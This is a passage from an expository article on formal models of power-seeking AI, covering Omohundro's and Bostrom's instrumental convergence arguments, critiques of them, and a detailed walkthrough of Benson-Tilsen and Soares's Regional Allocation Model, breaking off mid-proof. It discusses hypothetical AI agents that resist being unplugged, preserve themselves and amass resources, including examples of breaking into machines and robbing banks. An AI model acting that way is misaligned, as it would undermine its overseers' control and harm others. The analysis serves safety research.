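# Formal models of feasible strategies and resource constraints for power-seeking agents

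## Instrumental goals and the idea of a feasible strategy

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to a further end, while a final goal is an end it values for its own sake. Some means serve many different ends. Money, for example, is useful to collectors, travellers and philanthropists. Such a means is called a *convergent instrumental goal*. Even an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals therefore has some grounds for predicting what the agent will try to get.

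Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed survival, resources, information and open options as convergent goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that much of this list counts as power, since resources or information can help an agent achieve its goals. The worry about "power-seeking" is therefore that an AI system with a harmless-looking purpose might gather power that nobody meant it to have. Writers first argued for this claim in prose, but since 2015 several researchers have tried to prove versions of it in small mathematical models, where they can specify every course of action open to an agent and work out which is best.

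### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His recurring example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference transcript, explained that the robot would resist being unplugged because it can't play chess when it is switched off. The robot would also benefit from faster computers, and from money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a reason to break into machines and rob banks. That last example comes from Omohundro (2013), *Rational agents have universal drives*, a restatement that sorts the drives into four groups: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

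The argument about resources is that most goals need physical and computational resources, and having more of them usually allows a better outcome. A system that maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks the action with the best average result by its own values, will therefore adopt acquiring resources as a subgoal. In the talk, Omohundro listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter.

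Omohundro used an argument from economics to argue that an AI system would become a maximiser. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in a circle, spending money without ending up better off. Rivals can exploit such faults, so a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove them first. Tarsney doubts that arguments of this kind succeed, but he keeps the maximising agent as the standard account of instrumental rationality. Most of the formal work does the same, so its results concern agents that maximise and do not establish whether a given AI system is one of them.

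The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, which a convergent goal doesn't require. For example, people feel no urge to file a tax return, but filing one is a fairly convergent goal for those who want to stay out of trouble.

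Later models took up Bostrom's argument about resources almost directly. He argued that a superintelligent agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet still has reason to harvest matter and energy elsewhere, since it could use them to compute better plans for the planet or to build stronger defences around it. He added two qualifications that retellings often omit. The agent may not find the effort worthwhile if it has no easy way to acquire resources, or if equally powerful competitors have already taken those within reach.

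Bostrom's sentence contains two claims, that having resources would help with most goals and that many agents will pursue resources. He joins them with the word "implying", and much of the later criticism targets that inference. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes the same distinction under other names. Both deny that the second follows from the first. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

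Gallow rejects the reply that a superintelligent agent could get wealth or technology so easily that such reasons against pursuing them would fade. A drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small has already assumed something about the agent's desires, which the thesis was supposed to leave open. This seems right as far as it goes. Skill can reduce the time and energy a project takes, but how much a lost hour matters still depends on what else the agent could have done with the hour and on what the agent values, so a formal model has to specify both.

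An argument for one drive also need not support the others, so a theorem about acquiring resources does not settle whether an agent would preserve its goals or whether rationality requires it to. Gallow finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards preserving those desires, but finds no such bias towards acquiring resources. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

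### An agent, a locked room and a key

In a hypothetical example, an agent is in a corridor. A locked door leads to a room with a lamp that is off. The agent takes one action at each time step.

A *state* is a complete description of the world at one time step. Here, that description needs three facts: where the agent is, whether the lamp is lit, and whether the agent has the key. The first two go in the state. The third could too, but models of resources usually record what the agent owns separately. The agent has three *actions*: it can wait, which changes nothing; enter the room, if it is in the corridor and has the key; or flip the lamp's switch, if it is in the room. It cannot leave the room once inside. The *transition function* gives the next state from the current state and the action. For example, taking the action "enter" in the state "corridor, lamp off" leads to "room, lamp off".

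A *strategy* is a full plan of actions. In a world without chance, it can be a list with one action for each step. Otherwise, it has to cover every choice point the agent might reach, which is how Tarsney defines the term. The *feasible set* contains all the strategies that obey the transition rules and the limits on action at every step. "Switch, then enter" is not feasible, whether or not the agent has the key, because the lamp is out of reach from the corridor.

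With two steps to act in, the agent's feasible strategies are these:

| Strategy | Final state | Feasible without the key? | Feasible with the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait, wait | corridor, lamp off | yes | yes |
| wait, enter | room, lamp off | no | yes |
| enter, wait | room, lamp off | no | yes |
| enter, switch | room, lamp on | no | yes |

The table does not yet include goals. A *utility function* adds them by giving each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. A feasible strategy is an *optimal strategy* if no other feasible strategy scores higher. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if the lamp ends up lit and 0 otherwise. Without the key, its only feasible strategy scores 0 and is optimal because there is no alternative. With the key, it can score 1. An agent whose utility is 1 if it ends in the corridor scores 1 with or without the key, so the key has no value to it.

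Neither agent does worse for having the key, and this holds generally. Write $F$ for the feasible set without some resource, $F'$ for the feasible set with it, and $U(s)$ for the utility of a strategy $s$. If the resource only adds strategies, so that everything in $F$ is also in $F'$, then

$$\max_{s \in F'} U(s) \;\geq\; \max_{s \in F} U(s).$$

When an agent's list of feasible strategies grows, its best available strategy cannot get worse. It gets strictly better when every optimal strategy in $F'$ needs the resource. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) use this reasoning in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to argue that resources are never detrimental, because they only widen an agent's freedom of action, and that they have positive value when the best strategy includes an action that requires them.

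Gallow objects that more options are not always worth having, because they take longer to consider and may cause resentment among those who have fewer. People do face these drawbacks, but the agent in the corridor does not, because its model has no penalty for time spent thinking and includes no other agents. The model could include both drawbacks, but then the resource would no longer only add strategies, and the inequality's premise would not hold.

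The inequality also concerns *having* the key, and getting it is a different thing. Hang the key on a hook in the corridor, add the action "take", and allow three steps. There are now eight feasible strategies. Four begin with taking the key and go on as in the table. The other four begin with waiting:

- wait, wait, wait
- wait, wait, take
- wait, take, wait
- wait, take, enter

The agent that values a lit lamp has one optimal strategy: take, enter, switch. An agent that only values being in the room at the end has four, and all of them involve taking the key. The agent that values ending in the corridor also has four. Three of these take the key, although it doesn't help, and one leaves it on the hook. So *some* optimal strategy for this last agent takes the key, but not *every* one does. We can predict that an agent will take the key only if every optimal strategy does, so it matters which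 of the two claims a theorem about resources establishes.

A small version of Gallow's billionaire example can be built by adding a bell to the corridor. If the agent can ring the bell once per step and utility is the number of rings, which the state must then count, the unique best strategy is to ring three times. Being given a key at the start would do this agent no harm, but fetching one would use up a step and leave it with one fewer ring.

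Whether the agent takes the key therefore depends on both its utility function and its feasible set. If the door is unlocked, the agent that values the lamp no longer needs the key. If taking the key doesn't use up a step, the bell-ringer no longer has a reason to leave it alone. Neither change alters the agents' goals. If a model lets agents acquire resources without using up steps and makes most outcomes depend on those resources, power-seeking will appear nearly everywhere in it, and that result will owe as much to these assumptions as to the nature of rational agency, so a claim about power-seeking has to state what the agent can do.

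The same vocabulary helps answer the common objection that nobody can predict the plans of an agent much cleverer than its makers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant this for particular plans, but compare the case to playing a far stronger chess program, where you can predict that it will win without knowing its next move. Similarly, "gather resources" is a large class of strategies, and one may be able to show that the best strategy is in that class without knowing which one it is. In the corridor, seven of the eight strategies take the key at some point. That count alone is not enough to predict that an optimal agent will take the key, since such an agent does not choose its strategy at random. Predicting this requires showing that the best strategies are among those seven.

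### The first resource model

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wrote *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* with contributions from Nate Soares, according to *New paper*, a blog post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 26 November 2015. Benson-Tilsen was a doctoral candidate at Berkeley and an associate of MIRI, which works on the safety of advanced AI, and Soares was MIRI's executive director. They presented the paper as a poster at a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In the acknowledgements, they credit Benya Fallenstein with the core idea of the model.

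The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom had so far been philosophical, and some readers found them obvious while others found them preposterous. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted a formal setting for checking these arguments. They warned that their theorems were not mathematically difficult and would look trivial to anyone already convinced. In their model, an agent divides its resources among the regions of a universe and acts in each region at each step. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) counts the model among the earliest formalisations of the argument from power-seeking and gives it the name Regional Allocation Model. Later authors built on quite different foundations, so their results are hard to compare unless one asks the same questions about each.

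In the corridor example, three actions and a lock determine what is feasible. A richer model must also specify whether the agent keeps resources it doesn't spend, whether resources can run out, and whether anyone can stop the agent from taking them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat a growing stock of resources as the sign of power. A few years later, Alexander Turner and colleagues looked instead at how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. Thorstad points out that most people pursue some money but very few pursue control of the world, so a proof that agents want some power doesn't show how much they would pursue.

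"Most goals" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how to count them. The table has three distinct final states, and if each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent needs the key two times in three. Suppose instead that the lamp can shine in ten colours, each reachable with one flip of the switch and each counted as a separate state. The agent then needs the key eleven times in twelve, although the door and the key haven't changed.

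Tarsney objects that the existing theorems assume a lot about the agent's situation, such as the division into regions and the rules by which resources produce more resources, and that they can give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proof also assumes that the agent finds the best strategy in its feasible set, however large the set is. They concede that this comes close to assuming omniscience, and that their model cannot show when an agent with limited powers of search would begin to act in the same way.

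## The Regional Allocation Model: states, resources and the feasible set

Most later theorems about power-seeking build on a model by Turner and colleagues that does not represent resources separately. Thorstad lists the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares as the exception. In their Regional Allocation Model, resources are objects that the agent holds, allocates to parts of the universe and gets back.

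### Regions and actions

The universe has $n$ regions. At each time step, region $i$ is in some state $s_i$ from a set $S_i$ of possible states, and the agent chooses an action $a_i$ for it from a set $A_i$. (The letter $s$ stands for states from here on, and $\sigma$ for strategies.) Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that all sets are finite, to avoid infinitely many strategies. Each region has its own transition function,

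$$T_i : A_i \times S_i \to S_i,$$

which takes the action in region $i$ and the region's present state, and gives its next state. The transition function $T$ for the whole universe applies each $T_i$ to its own region. Nothing happens by chance, so a strategy can be a fixed list of actions, and what happens in one region has no direct effect on the state of another.

The corridor example needs some changes to fit this scheme. One region is now a hook, which is either full (the key hangs on it) or bare, and a second region is a room, which is either dark or lit. The agent no longer has a location and acts on both the hook and the room at every step.

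### The resource pool

The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains all resources that could ever exist in the model. The resource pool $R^t$ is the subset of $\mathcal{R}$ that the agent holds at time $t$. Before acting, the agent makes an allocation by giving each region $i$ a possibly empty share $R_i^t$ of the pool. The shares must be disjoint, so no resource goes to two regions in the same step. The agent may leave some resources unallocated.

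Because the pool is a set, it can't contain two copies of the same thing. If $e$ is a unit of energy, then $\{e\} \cup \{e\} = \{e\}$, so an agent that already has $e$ gains nothing from a second $e$. Two units of energy must therefore be distinct tokens, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the rules must make them interchangeable by letting either one permit the same actions. Each newly produced unit also needs a name that isn't already in the pool, because if a mine yields $e_1$ when the agent already has $e_1$, the yield is wasted. Spending $e_1$ and spending $e_2$ count as different strategies even though they do the same thing, which is another reason not to draw conclusions from the number of strategies that use a resource. Using a set also means the agent can never own more than the finite set $\mathcal{R}$. The model has no tighter limit on what the agent can hold, such as the capacity of a battery.

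A region's share $R_i$ determines the set of actions $A_i(R_i) \subseteq A_i$ that the agent may take there. In the example, the agent can flip the switch in the room only if it allocates the key to the room. The allowed actions depend on the share and not on the state of the region, so "take" is still allowed when the hook is bare, but it has no effect. The model can therefore represent an obstacle either as a lack of a resource that the action needs or as an allowed action that changes nothing.

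What comes back from a region depends on its resource transition function,

$$T_i^R : \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{R}) \times A_i \times S_i \to \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{R}),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{R})$ is the collection of all subsets of $\mathcal{R}$. The function takes the region's share, the action and the region's state, and gives the set of resources that the agent receives from that region one step later. This can be the whole share, as when a key survives being used. It can be less, as when fuel burns, or it can include something new. The pool as a whole then follows the update rule

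$$R^{t+1} = \Big(R^t \setminus \bigsqcup_i R_i^t\Big) \;\cup\; \bigcup_i T_i^R(R_i^t, a_i^t, s_i^t).$$

The symbol $\bigsqcup_i R_i^t$ stands for all the shares combined. The first part of the formula is therefore the resources the agent left unallocated, and the second part is the resources the regions returned. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write the right-hand side as $T^R(R^t, \bar a^t, \bar s^t)$, where a bar marks a list with one entry for each region.

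Every region also has an action called HALT, which needs no resources, so $\text{HALT} \in A_i(\emptyset)$. An agent with an empty pool therefore always has an allowed action. A region's state can still change under HALT, since $T_i(\text{HALT}, s_i)$ may be any state in $S_i$. For example, a fire can go on burning. A strategy must end with HALT in every region.

Here is one strategy for an agent that starts with nothing and has two steps before the final HALT:

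| Step | State at the start | Pool | Allocation | At the hook | In the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hook full, room dark | empty | none | take | HALT |
| 1 | hook bare, room dark | key | key to the room | HALT | switch |
| 2 | hook bare, room lit | key | none | HALT | HALT |

The agent acts in every region at every step, so gathering resources in one region takes no time away from the others. In the corridor, an agent that valued only ringing a bell lost one ring if it stopped to fetch the key. If the bell is a third region, the agent can take the key and ring the bell in the same step, so it loses no rings. A modeller can restore the tradeoff by adding one token, a "hand", which every action except HALT needs and then returns. Because the hand can go to only one region per step, the agent can again do only one thing at a time.

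### The feasible set

The universe starts in a given state $\bar s^0$ and the agent starts with a given pool $R^0$. A strategy consists of a sequence of actions $\bar a^0, \bar a^1, \dots, \bar a^k$ together with an allocation for each step. It belongs to the feasible set, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares call $\text{Feasible}$, if some sequence of states and pools satisfies four conditions at every step:

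- $\bar s^{t+1} = T(\bar a^t, \bar s^t)$. Each region moves to the state that its transition function gives.
- $R^{t+1} = T^R(R^t, \bar a^t, \bar s^t)$. The pool follows the update rule.
- $a_i^t \in A_i(R_i^t)$. In each region, the agent takes an action that the region's share allows.
- $\bigsqcup_i R_i^t \subseteq R^t$. The agent allocates only what it has.

The published paper gives the third condition as $\bar a_i^t \in A_i(R^t)$, which uses the whole pool instead of the region's share. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the text that introduces allocations requires each action to come from $A_i(R_i^t)$. As printed, the condition would let an agent with a single key flip the switch in every locked room at once, without allocating the key to any of them.

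In the example, "HALT, then switch" is not feasible from an empty pool because there is no key to allocate at step 1. The strategy in the table is feasible. Choosing HALT everywhere and allocating nothing satisfies all four conditions from any starting point, so the feasible set is never empty.

Two variants of the definition let one reason about parts of a plan. In the first, the agent receives extra resources from outside: $\text{Feasible}(\langle P^k \rangle)$ contains the strategies that become possible when a set $P^t$ joins the pool after each step $t$, so that

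$$R^{t+1} = T^R(R^t, \bar a^t, \bar s^t) \cup P^t.$$

*Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, a forum post by a doctoral student in computer science, lists this formula as a possible error, suggesting that the union might need to be with the resources left unused at time $t$ instead. $T^R$ already includes those resources, and the union adds $P^t$ to them.

The second variant covers only a set of regions $L$. A *partial strategy* gives actions and allocations for just those regions, and $\text{Feasible}_L$ contains the partial strategies that would be feasible if no other regions existed. Combining the two variants gives $\text{Feasible}_L(\langle P^k \rangle)$, the partial strategies that would be feasible given a stream of outside resources $\langle P^k \rangle$. A *cheap lunch* is a partial strategy in this set, for a single region, that returns whatever resources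 the agent lends to that region.

We can join partial strategies for different regions if they agree wherever they overlap, but the joined plan may not be feasible even if both parts are. Suppose the agent has one key and there are two locked rooms. Lighting either room at step 0 is feasible if we ignore the other, but lighting both would require the key to be in two places at once. So when we argue that the agent can add a new project in one region to an existing plan elsewhere, we have to check that the two don't compete for the same resources.

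### What the agent values and how it chooses

Each region has a utility function $U_i$, which gives a number to each of the region's states. The agent's overall utility is the sum,

$$U(\bar s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i),$$

and the value of a strategy is the utility of the *final* state it leads to. The agent $\mathcal{A}$ takes the best strategy in the feasible set:

$$\mathcal{A} = \underset{\sigma \,\in\, \text{Feasible}}{\arg\max}\; U(\bar s^k),$$

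where $\bar s^k$ is the state at the end of $\sigma$. For a fixed number of steps there are finitely many feasible strategies and at least one, so a best strategy exists. Several may tie, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't specify which of them the agent picks, because they want to prove things about the whole set of optimal strategies.

The resource pool doesn't appear in the utility function. An agent that ends with a thousand tokens scores no higher than one that ends with none, if the regions are in the same states. Any tendency to gather resources in this model must therefore come from what the resources let the agent do before the end. This makes the model better suited to studying instrumental goals, since gathering resources would prove nothing about such goals if the utility function rewarded holding them.

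The assumption that an agent values only the final state is stronger than it may look. An agent that wants the room lit at step 100 loses nothing by leaving it dark for the first ninety-nine steps, or by wrecking it and repairing it in time, so it can spend nearly the whole history accumulating resources without compromising its goal. In Thorstad's restatement of the model, the agent instead maximises total utility over all time steps, so it loses utility for every step the room is dark. The original definition can represent this if the modeller adds a running total of past utility to each region's state and defines $U_i$ by that total, much as the bell-ringer's state had to count the rings. Without that total, the agent does not care how long the room stays dark before the final step.

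The definitions specify that the agent is a maximiser but otherwise leave open what kind of system it is. MIRI presented this as a strength because it allows some general conclusions about safety research even though nobody knows how or when highly advanced systems will be built. The drawback is that the agent is nearly omniscient, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede. It has its plan before the first step and uses no resources to search for it.

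### A larger pool never removes a strategy

Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not separately prove their claim that resources are never detrimental, but it follows from the definitions in a few lines.

Take two agents that face the same universe, one starting with the pool $R^0$ and the other with a larger pool $Q^0$, so that $R^0 \subseteq Q^0$. The claim is that every strategy feasible for the first agent is also feasible for the second, and ends in the same state. Let the second agent copy the first exactly, making the same allocations and taking the same actions, and leave its surplus idle. The regions then pass through the same states, because $T_i$ depends only on the action and the state. Suppose that at some step $t$ the second agent still has everything the first one has, so that $R^t \subseteq Q^t$. Then the same allocations fit inside its pool. Each region gets the same share, so the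 same actions are allowed, and each region returns the same resources. Write $X$ for everything the regions return. At the next step,

$$R^{t+1} = \Big(R^t \setminus \bigsqcup_i R_i^t\Big) \cup X \;\subseteq\; \Big(Q^t \setminus \bigsqcup_i R_i^t\Big) \cup X = Q^{t+1},$$

so the second agent again has everything the first one has. This was true at step 0, so it is true at every step.

A larger starting pool can therefore add strategies but not remove any, so the best attainable utility can't fall. This result covers the resources the agent starts with, not the cost of acquiring more. The proof doesn't assume that a region offers more actions when it receives a bigger share. In principle, an extra token could make some actions unavailable in the region that receives it, but the agent can avoid this by not sending the token there. The misprinted condition would undermine this argument, because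 if the allowed actions in each region depended on the whole pool, even an unused token could rule out an action somewhere. The proof would then need a further assumption to exclude that possibility.

Leaving the surplus idle relies on free storage, the assumption that unallocated resources carry over to the next step without loss or upkeep. More generally, let $K$ be a storage rule that turns a set $I$ of idle resources into $K(I)$ after one step, with $K(I) = I$ under free storage. The proof above still works whenever $I \subseteq J$ implies $K(I) \subseteq K(J)$, meaning that adding idle resources never removes anything from what carries over.

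Some kinds of decay pass this test. If every idle token vanishes after one step, the second agent loses its surplus and ends up in the same state as the first, with the same strategies. This decay removes the benefit of saving and makes any plan that depends on it infeasible for both agents, but it doesn't make the richer agent worse off.

A storage rule can fail the test if it lets one resource use up another. Suppose an agent has one token of fuel and needs it at step 1 to light a lamp that can't be lit any earlier. It waits for one step, burns the fuel and gets utility 1. Now add a crate of frozen food to its starting pool, and suppose that keeping an idle crate cold consumes idle fuel. After one step the agent has the crate and no fuel. The plan that worked for the poorer agent is no longer feasible, and if the crate can't help light the lamp, the best attainable utility drops from 1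 to 0. Decay that spreads has the same effect, for example when a rotten apple spoils the apples stored with it.

The richer agent could avoid this problem if there were a region where it could dump the crate for free at step 0. Free disposal can therefore replace free storage, although the agent then follows a slightly different strategy from the one it was copying. Real owners often have neither, because warehouses charge rent and nuclear waste is expensive to get rid of.

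In the published model, no region's transition function can affect an idle resource, so it can't degrade or be stolen. A modeller who wants a leaking battery has to make the charge part of some region's state, where $T_i$ can drain it, and treat it as a resource only when the agent draws on it. This assumption is implicit in the first half of the update rule, and it is one of the specific rules about resources that make Tarsney doubt how widely the theorem applies. A commenter on the *Walkthrough* similarly objected to the claim that anyone had "proven" instrumental convergence, arguing that researchers can build toy models in which it occurs but must then ask how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how relevant the model is to reality. The same commenter expected instrumental convergence to hold in a wide class of toy models. That may well be right when the drawbacks of storing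 a resource are small compared with what the resource can do, but the claim that resources are *never* detrimental would no longer hold.

### Encoding technology, travel, death and computing power

The definitions don't restrict resources to matter and energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe how to represent technology as a resource, where technology means machines and techniques that turn some resources into others. An action replaces the input resources with the output resources, and the agent can take it only if it also allocates the resource that stands for the technology. For example, a region might allow the action "smelt" if the agent allocates it a furnace and some ore, and then return the furnace and some iron.

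This works well for a furnace, which can be in only one place, but people can use a technique, such as a recipe, in every region at once. Because allocations are disjoint, a single token can't be allocated to more than one region. A technique therefore needs one token for each region, and learning it has to produce all of them together.

The second thing Benson-Tilsen and Soares encode is space travel. At first, the agent's actions in a distant region have no effect. They begin to matter once the agent obtains and spends the resources that represent the prerequisites of the journey. For example, the region's state could record whether the agent has arrived, and the transition function could ignore ordinary actions until it has. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call space travel a convergent instrumental goal, since influence over more regions lets the agent arrange them to its liking or use what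 they contain.

The model is less suited to representing survival and intelligence, two items from the lists of Omohundro and Bostrom. To represent the agent's death, Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a setting in which the agent permanently loses every action that has an effect if certain regions enter certain states. To represent computing power, they suggest that the agent's actions have an effect only every hundred turns until it acquires certain resources that let it act more often. They call both solutions "somewhat ad hoc".

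In the Regional Allocation Model, the allowed actions in a region depend only on its share of resources, and their effects depend only on the region's own state. If the agent's "body" is in region 1, its destruction can therefore affect region 2 only through the resource pool. Suppose the body, while intact, issues a permit for each region at every step, and every effective action uses one up. With free storage, the agent can save a permit and use it after its own death. To prevent this, the modeller can date each permit and put a clock in each region, so that an old permit authorises only actions that no longer have any effect. This works, but the modeller has decided by hand what counts as dying and what follows from it, so it is hardly a discovery that the agent protects its body.

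Computing power is easier to encode, since a clock in each region can count the hundred turns. But this encoding only captures speed of action. More processors would normally help an agent think of better plans, but this agent already has the best plan in the feasible set before it owns any processors. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect that a model of agents with limited reasoning could reveal convergent goals that theirs can't, such as acquiring computing power, learning logical truths that are hard to compute, or becoming more rational.

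### Independent regions and an agent outside the world

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions so they can describe an agent that has a use for some part of the universe but doesn't care what happens there. They want to examine the argument that such an agent would leave that part alone. They assume that the regions are independent both in how the world works and in what the agent values. They admit that this isn't entirely realistic, since physics is continuous and has no built-in boundaries.

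The first kind means that a region's next state depends only on its present state and the agent's action there. For example, smoke from a factory in one region can't drift into the next. Regions influence each other only through the resources the agent takes from one and uses in another. The model therefore excludes accidental side effects across borders, and any harm the agent does in a region comes from an action it chose there. This may understate the danger from a powerful agent, which could ruin a place it never set out to use.

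Independence in values rules out goals that concern how regions relate to each other. Suppose an agent wants the lamps in two rooms to match, with utility 1 if both are on or both are off, and 0 otherwise. Any sum of separate utilities for the two rooms satisfies

$$U(\text{on},\text{on}) + U(\text{off},\text{off}) = U(\text{on},\text{off}) + U(\text{off},\text{on}),$$

because each side adds up the same four numbers. For the matching agent the left side is 2 and the right side is 0, so no such sum can represent its goal. One can merge the two rooms into a single region, where any utility function is possible. Merging also lets smoke drift between them. But each merger removes a boundary, and an agent can be indifferent only to a whole region. In a universe with one region, an agent that is indifferent to it cares about nothing, and the case that the authors set out to study has disappeared.

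The agent is outside all the regions. It has no parts that could break, and its reasoning uses no energy, unless a modeller adds these features explicitly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that this gives the agent a special status in the laws of physics. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that separating the agent from its environment is standard in models of rational action. The paper surveys the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their environment. Such an agent has to fit its model of the world inside the world, and to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can be modified and can work against each other.

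The model can't address whether an agent would resist changes to its goals, because the agent's utility function is fixed and no state of the universe is one in which it has different goals. The model covers self-preservation only through the ad hoc encoding. Benson-Tilsen and Soares nevertheless conclude that their model suggests powerful AI systems are likely to have incentives both to preserve themselves and to amass resources. Their theorems concern resources, and the claim about self-preservation rests on the encoding, which they sketch in one sentence.

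"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" names two possible starting points for putting the agent inside the environment: the "space-time embedded intelligence" of Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, and the "reflective oracles" of Benya Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor, a framework for powerful agents that reason about an environment that contains them. The second might also help model rival agents competing for the same resources. The current model treats other agents as part of a region's transition function and assumes the agent can predict their actions.

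## When an optimal agent takes resources from a region it does not value

Suppose an agent has no preferences about what happens in some region of the universe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue informally that, since extra resources never make an agent worse off, it will take any action that gives it more resources, including taking them from that region, unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to.

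The theorems show that an optimal agent *may* take resources from the region if it loses nothing by doing so, but *must* take them only if they make a better outcome possible somewhere else.

### Null actions and lunches

The theorems use six terms. The examples below again use the key on its hook and the locked room with a lamp. The hook and the room are separate regions, and the agent values only the room.

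| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Null action | It returns nothing beyond the region's share: $T_i^R(R_i, a_i, s_i) \subseteq R_i$. | Flipping the switch returns only the key. |
| Indifferent agent | $U_i$ has the same value for every state of region $i$. | The agent doesn't care whether the hook is full or bare. |
| Resource-preserving action | It returns at least the region's share: $T_i^R(R_i, a_i, s_i) \supseteq R_i$. | The agent gets the key back after using it. |
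| Cheap lunch | A partial strategy for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one is non-null. | The agent uses a ladder to reach a high hook, and then has both the ladder and the key. |
| Free lunch | A cheap lunch that needs no resources at any step. | The hook is within reach, so the agent just takes the key. |
| Compatible | The lunch uses only resources that the main strategy doesn't need in other regions at that step. | No other region needs the ladder while the agent is using it at the hook. |

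Write $P^t$ for the share that the lunch uses at step $t$. The lunch is compatible with a strategy $\sigma$ if, at every step,

$$P^t \subseteq R^t \setminus \bigsqcup_{j \neq i} R_j^t .$$

The lunch can therefore use anything that $\sigma$ leaves idle or sends to region $i$ itself.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that null actions never have instrumental value, because they produce no resources for use in other regions. This is true of a null action taken alone, but a null action can be a necessary step towards acquiring resources. For example, digging a mine shaft is a null action because it yields no ore, but the agent may have to dig before it can extract anything. The theorems still hold because they concern whether a strategy contains *at least one* non-null action, and a strategy of digging and then mining contains one.

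### Some optimal strategy takes the resources

Lemma 1 applies to a feasible strategy $\sigma$ whose actions in region $i$ are all null, and a cheap lunch in region $i$ that is compatible with $\sigma$. The strategy $\sigma'$ that follows the lunch in region $i$ and $\sigma$ everywhere else is also feasible. If the agent is indifferent to region $i$, $\sigma'$ has the same utility as $\sigma$.

The proof works like the one for a larger starting pool. Let $R^t$ be the pool under $\sigma$ and $Q^t$ the pool under $\sigma'$, which are equal at the start. If $R^t \subseteq Q^t$ at step $t$, the agent can give the other regions the same shares as before, and compatibility ensures that the lunch's share also fits. The other regions then return the same resources, which we can call $X$, so

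$$R^{t+1} \subseteq \Big(R^t \setminus \bigsqcup_{j \neq i} R_j^t\Big) \cup X \subseteq \Big(Q^t \setminus \bigsqcup_{j \neq i} R_j^t\Big) \cup X \subseteq Q^{t+1}.$$

The first inclusion holds because a null action returns at most its share, and the last holds because the lunch returns at least its share. The new pool therefore contains the old one at the next step and, by induction, at every step. The other regions end in the same states under both strategies, and the agent is indifferent to the final state of region $i$, so the utilities are equal.

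By Theorem 1, if an agent is indifferent to region $i$ and some optimal strategy has a compatible cheap lunch there, then some optimal strategy has a non-null action in that region. This follows almost immediately from Lemma 1. If the original strategy has no non-null action there, we can add the cheap lunch without losing utility. The corollary covers free lunches, which need no resources and so are compatible with every strategy, making a single free lunch in the region enough.

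The corollary may describe only a tie between optimal strategies. For an agent that wants the room to stay dark, one optimal strategy takes the key, as the corollary requires, and another leaves it on the hook. Thorstad reads the result similarly, as showing only that agents don't mind taking cheap lunches in regions they are indifferent to.

The proof of Lemma 1 relies only on the return of each share, not on the lunch yielding something new. So if the agent can turn the hook upside down without using up any resources, the same proof gives an optimal strategy in which it does so. An agent indifferent to the region has no reason to avoid any change there that uses up no resources, and taking resources is only one such change.

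Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw a more cautious conclusion from Theorem 1 than from their informal argument. They say it may be very difficult to rule out that an agent will act on a region it is indifferent to, since one would have to check that no plan for that region is a cheap lunch compatible with any optimal strategy. This is a reasonable warning for anyone who can't control how the agent breaks ties. A designer with that control can easily address the problem by having the agent choose an optimal strategy that leaves the region alone, if one exists.

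### When every optimal strategy takes something

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which leaving the region alone is not optimal. Let $u$ be the best outcome the agent can reach in the other regions without any resources from region $i$. The agent keeps its starting pool and can still gather resources elsewhere. Now suppose there is a plan $\beta$ for the other regions and a cheap lunch in region $i$ that meet three conditions:

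1. The lunch is compatible with $\beta$.
2. The lunch yields whatever additional resources $\beta$ needs, in time for $\beta$ to use them.
3. $\beta$ achieves a strictly better outcome than $u$, so $U(\beta) > u$.

If the agent is indifferent to region $i$, then every optimal strategy has a non-null action there.

The proof first combines $\beta$ with the lunch. This combination is feasible because the lunch returns its share at every step and yields the new resources that $\beta$ needs.

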